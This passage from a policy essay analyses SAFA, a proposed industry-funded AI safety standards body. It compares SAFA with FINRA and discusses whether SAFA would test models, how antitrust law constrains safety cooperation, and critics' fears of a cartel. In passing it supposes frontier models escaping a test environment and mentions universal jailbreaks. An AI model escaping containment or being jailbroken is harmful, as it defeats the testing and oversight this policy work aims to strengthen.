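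The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had begun discussing the body before September 12, when Amodei published his essay on slowing down. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15. On September 24, The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

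A private body is weaker than what any of the three companies' leaders asked for in July. Hassabis wanted federal oversight. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block a release from its first day, and Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

By September a working group was discussing who should lead SAFA. 李 lists several candidates for chief executive or chair, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The candidates for scientific adviser included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. METR takes no money from AI companies, so if Barnes joined a body they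 funded, METR would have to explain how it stayed independent of them.

A brief search in December found no announcement or news report of SAFA's launch, and nothing to support an online claim that it had formally launched in early October. The Information's later date therefore looks more reliable, though the companies could still miss it.

On December 3, administration officials met six signatories of the White House Accord, including SAFA's three founders. The companies agreed that by December 31 they would hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and that they would aim for an independent board committee to meet by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If SAFA starts work in 2027, its founders will have chosen their auditors before it could certify any.

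### The model from Wall Street

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates firms that buy and sell securities for the American public. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that writes and enforces rules, licenses people who work in the industry, watches markets for manipulation and settles disputes.

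FINRA is private, but US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. FINRA examines these firms and can fine, suspend or expel those that break its rules. An expelled firm generally can't go on serving the public. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, so a firm that thinks its competitors have used the rules against it can appeal to a public body.

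Even with these powers, FINRA has many critics. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over ordinary investors. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted," it labelled none, which is strikingly few for a new power. SLCG, a consultancy, judged from public records that at least 13 firms deserved the label, though it advises lawyers in securities disputes and so may be quicker to find fault.

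Low fines would be an even bigger problem with AI. Suppose a test delays a model's release by a month, which costs the developer $100 million in lost sales. A $5 million fine for skipping the test would hardly affect the developer's decision, whereas a ban on selling the model would.

SAFA, as described in September, has borrowed FINRA's source of expertise but few of its powers:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, according to the September reports |
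|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms serving the public | Voluntary testing at first, compulsory later | Undecided; Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the founders |
| Money | Members' fees | Mostly from the industry | Apparently not announced |
| Government oversight | SEC | US government | None |
| Rules | How firms treat customers and conduct business | Tests for dangerous abilities, plus recommended company practices | Tests before release, incident reports, safety commitments and auditors' qualifications |
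| Checks | Examines firms and watches trading | Tests models | Undecided whether it will test models |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no US deployment for a model that fails | Not announced |

Enforcement is the largest gap. Without legal backing, SAFA could publish a finding that a member had broken a rule, or expel the member. Expulsion would embarrass the company, but the company could keep selling its models. Customers could give SAFA some power by refusing to buy models that don't meet its standards. A hospital or bank might do so, especially if its insurer asked, but a consumer choosing a chatbot probably wouldn't.

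### Would it test models?

In September, the working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that SAFA would at least support developers' testing before release. According to 李, some members of the working group thought the American government's testing centre might not have the resources for increasingly complex tests, and wanted to add to the tests it already runs. Nobody had settled how SAFA and the government would divide the work.

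A body that only wrote standards would need few people. It would add no evaluation capacity, but it might save evaluators time, since firms such as Irregular now have to agree on the set-up of tests with each client separately. With a single standard for containing hacking tests, an evaluator could prepare one environment and use it for every client. If agreeing on a set-up takes three days per client and an evaluator has four clients, a common standard could save nine of the 12 days. But a mistake in the standard would affect all four clients.

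If SAFA hired its own testers, it could do more, but it would probably recruit many of them from existing evaluators and developers. SAFA would increase total testing capacity only if it also trained people or gave experienced testers more time with unreleased models.

If SAFA did the testing itself, it would also compete with the evaluators it certified for staff and access to models. It could avoid this conflict by paying certified evaluators to do the tests. That would give them funding that no single developer controlled, although three acting together might control it.

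### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a basic US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). They judge most others under the "rule of reason," which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

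Safety may not count as a benefit in that comparison. In 1978 a society of engineers that barred its members from competing on price argued before the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and it leaves exceptions to Congress. A court could also reject a safety defence from developers who agreed to delay a product, even if the delay made people safer.

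Felstead's 2025 paper lists several kinds of safety cooperation that leave each company free to compete. Developers could build and run tests together, share computing power for safety work, or jointly create models that they use only for testing. Each could still decide what to sell, when and at what price.

The paper also identifies four kinds of agreement that raise concern:

- limits on output, such as a promise to delay a model
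- price fixing, such as an agreed surcharge to pay for safety work
- market allocation, for example when one developer leaves medical research to another in return for having banks to itself
- exchange of sensitive commercial information, such as launch dates, prices or the abilities of unreleased models

Safety work can easily stray into the first and last of these. Felstead argues that a joint pause may be developers' most useful response to discovering a serious danger, but that it could also look like a textbook restriction on output. A test of an unreleased model shows how dangerous it is partly by showing how capable it is. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 exchange to released models because they feared regulatory scrutiny. The companies also had commercial reasons to keep new models to themselves, so the law may have had little effect on their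 decision.

One of his examples is directly relevant to lending staff to a rival. In its charter, OpenAI promises that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company can stop competing on its own without breaking it. But the other project would presumably have to accept OpenAI's help, and the two would then have an agreement under which OpenAI left the market. If OpenAI lent the project engineers but kept competing, the legal objection would be much weaker.

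### Two versions of a testing centre

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, pay for a centre that can test one model at a time, and each test takes four weeks. All three plan to release a model at the end of March. A court's decision would depend on the exact terms of their agreement.

In the version that looks lawful, the centre employs its own testers and has an independent director. Each developer tells the centre in confidence when its model will be ready, and the centre assigns testing slots by a published rule that puts the models with the most dangerous abilities first. A gets March, B April and C May. The centre sends each report to the model's developer and publishes a copy without trade secrets. C can wait for its slot, hire another evaluator or release its model in March after testing it alone. Any other developer can use the centre at the same price.

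This centre makes testing cheaper without stopping anyone from selling anything. It could still harm competition if it hired so many available biologists that a fourth developer, D, couldn't find any, so D's right to use the centre matters legally as well as for safety.

In the risky version, the heads of product at A, B and C meet to compare their launch plans. They agree that A will launch in March, B in April and C in May, and that nobody will launch early. The centre sends all its reports, including scores for general ability, to all three. D has to pay three times as much and wait until the founders have finished.

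The three models might come out on the same dates in both versions. But in the second, customers wait two months longer for C's model because the companies agreed to delay it, and A gets a month without a new competing product. B can also see A's scores before setting a price. The meeting would be hard to defend even if every test was excellent.

The most difficult case lies between them. Suppose the developers keep the independent centre and its confidential timetable, but promise not to release any model until the centre has tested it. C can then no longer skip its test, which makes the centre far more useful for safety. But the three have also agreed to withhold products until a body they fund gives permission. A law requiring the test would avoid most of this problem, because each developer would be obeying the government instead of keeping a promise to its competitors. Hassabis's compulsory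 stage would work this way, but SAFA could not impose such a requirement because it is a private body.

A shared centre also needs some information that the law discourages rivals from exchanging, because it can't schedule tests without knowing roughly when each model will be ready. It can collect the dates confidentially, but it has to tell C that the wait is eight weeks. Because the centre has only three members, C can then guess that the other two are about to launch. The centre could make this harder to guess by offering places in fixed periods and admitting more developers, but some testers would then be idle.

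### Existing law and proposed safe harbours

Congress has already reduced the antitrust risk of joint research between competitors. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. The Act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so Felstead thinks a well-drafted safety collaboration could qualify.

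The act also limits the damages companies might have to pay. Someone who wins an ordinary antitrust case can collect three times the harm suffered, but a venture that qualifies under the act pays only for the actual harm. Suppose a shared testing centre would save a developer $15 million, and its lawyers see a 1 percent chance that a court will find it liable for $1 billion of harm. The expected cost of liability is $30 million with triple damages and $10 million with actual damages, so the developer joins only if the act's limit applies.

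The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a joint pause. It also offers less to SAFA than to a testing centre. In 2004 Congress extended part of the protection to organisations that develop voluntary standards, if they follow an open process that balances the interests involved and allows appeals. The extension protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. SAFA might qualify if it gave outsiders a real say, but a body in which three competitors wrote the rules probably would not.

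Felstead proposes that Congress amend the act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce risk. A specific event, such as the discovery of a dangerous ability, would have to trigger each limit, and the process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review. For example, if SAFA's members found that their newest models could all escape from a test environment, they might agree to stop training larger ones for 60 days while they fixed the problem. Without a time limit and a reviewer, the leading developers could use the same clause to stop a race that was costing them money.

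His second proposal copies the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes. The act might already cover information about a new jailbreak that helps attackers. Felstead would add an explicit exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models, which could also protect warnings about biological risks or deception. But the exemption would do little for a developer that wanted to lend a rival ten testers or agree on a pause.

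The government could also act without Congress. Until December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. They withdrew the guidelines as outdated. Felstead suggests restoring them with a section on AI safety, and notes that Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal, had since become chair of the FTC. Restoring the old text would not be enough, because its general safety zone covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20 percent, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably exceed.

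Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. SAFA's founders could submit the centre's rules on scheduling and confidentiality and learn whether the department was likely to object. This is slower than relying on a guideline, but the answer would address their specific plan. Neither guidelines nor a favourable review would stop a rival or a customer from suing, so only Congress can remove most of the risk.

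Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. The request was reasonable, but a developer that wants to keep its testers for itself can also blame uncertainty about antitrust law for a decision it would have made anyway. Guidance would at least make that harder, because companies with a clear right to share would have to give another reason for refusing.

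FINRA faces less antitrust risk because it acts under a federal statute and the SEC supervises it. SAFA's founders are going ahead without government oversight, and so give up the best legal argument for the strictest rules they might adopt. The coordinated slowdown in Hassabis's proposal would carry far more antitrust risk for a private SAFA than for a body authorized by Congress.

### A higher minimum or a protected club

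Supporters see SAFA as a way to stop developers from competing by testing less. A common standard would let customers compare models, and a developer could spend an extra month on tests with less fear that a competitor would skip them. The idea also drew support beyond the three founders. Kahn reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Hassabis's proposal, and that David Sacks, who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation.

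A private body would also be harder for politicians to capture. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. The White House removed a new director of the government's testing centre after four days, which gives this argument some weight. However, a private body could still depend on the companies that pay for it.

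Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who is writing them. Cohere competes with all three founders, so it has its own interests here, but some people in the industry share his concern. According to 李, they fear that SAFA will make it harder for others to compete, particularly developers of open-source models, who may have no part in writing the standards.

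If meeting the standard costs $5 million for each release, that is 0.025 percent of annual revenue for a developer earning $20 billion a year and 5 percent for one earning $100 million. SAFA could exempt small developers or limit its rules to the most capable models. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers probably won't be part of the first round of evaluations. But SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier, so its founders could bring a rival under the rules just as it was catching up.

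The opposite risk is that the founders will set the minimum at whatever they already do. If the standard were strict, a founder would sometimes fail to meet it. Judging by FAR.AI's results, a rule against releasing models with known universal jailbreaks would have applied to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If SAFA adopted such a rule and Google delayed a release to comply, the cartel charge would be much harder to believe.

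Leaving out Meta may also weaken the minimum. ETV Bharat reports that Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. If the three founders follow a rule that Meta ignores, Meta gains an advantage whenever following the rule takes time. The founders might then ask the government to make the rule compulsory. This would improve safety if the rule was sound, but it would greatly benefit the founders if the rule mainly suited their own way of working.

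Critics of self-regulation doubt that the companies would police themselves even with the best standards. Kahn quotes Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner, who thinks conflicts of interest are unavoidable. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted that starting with a voluntary scheme was practical, but called for a precise plan to make it compulsory, with independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. SAFA does not seem to have published such a plan. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public concern by setting up yet another organisation.

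SAFA could also give lawmakers a reason to wait. The White House has already told the companies to agree on standards before it takes further action. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has called for the government to set formal standards and establish a regulator, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't only want to be left alone, though a company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer to write the first draft of the rules.

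Without waiting for them, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on November 18 that would have the state, not the companies, set the minimum standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Developers would need independent safety tests during training and development and at deployment, and the state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. These proposals are not yet law. If California adopts them, it will still have to write detailed tests, and SAFA's may be the only ones ready to copy.
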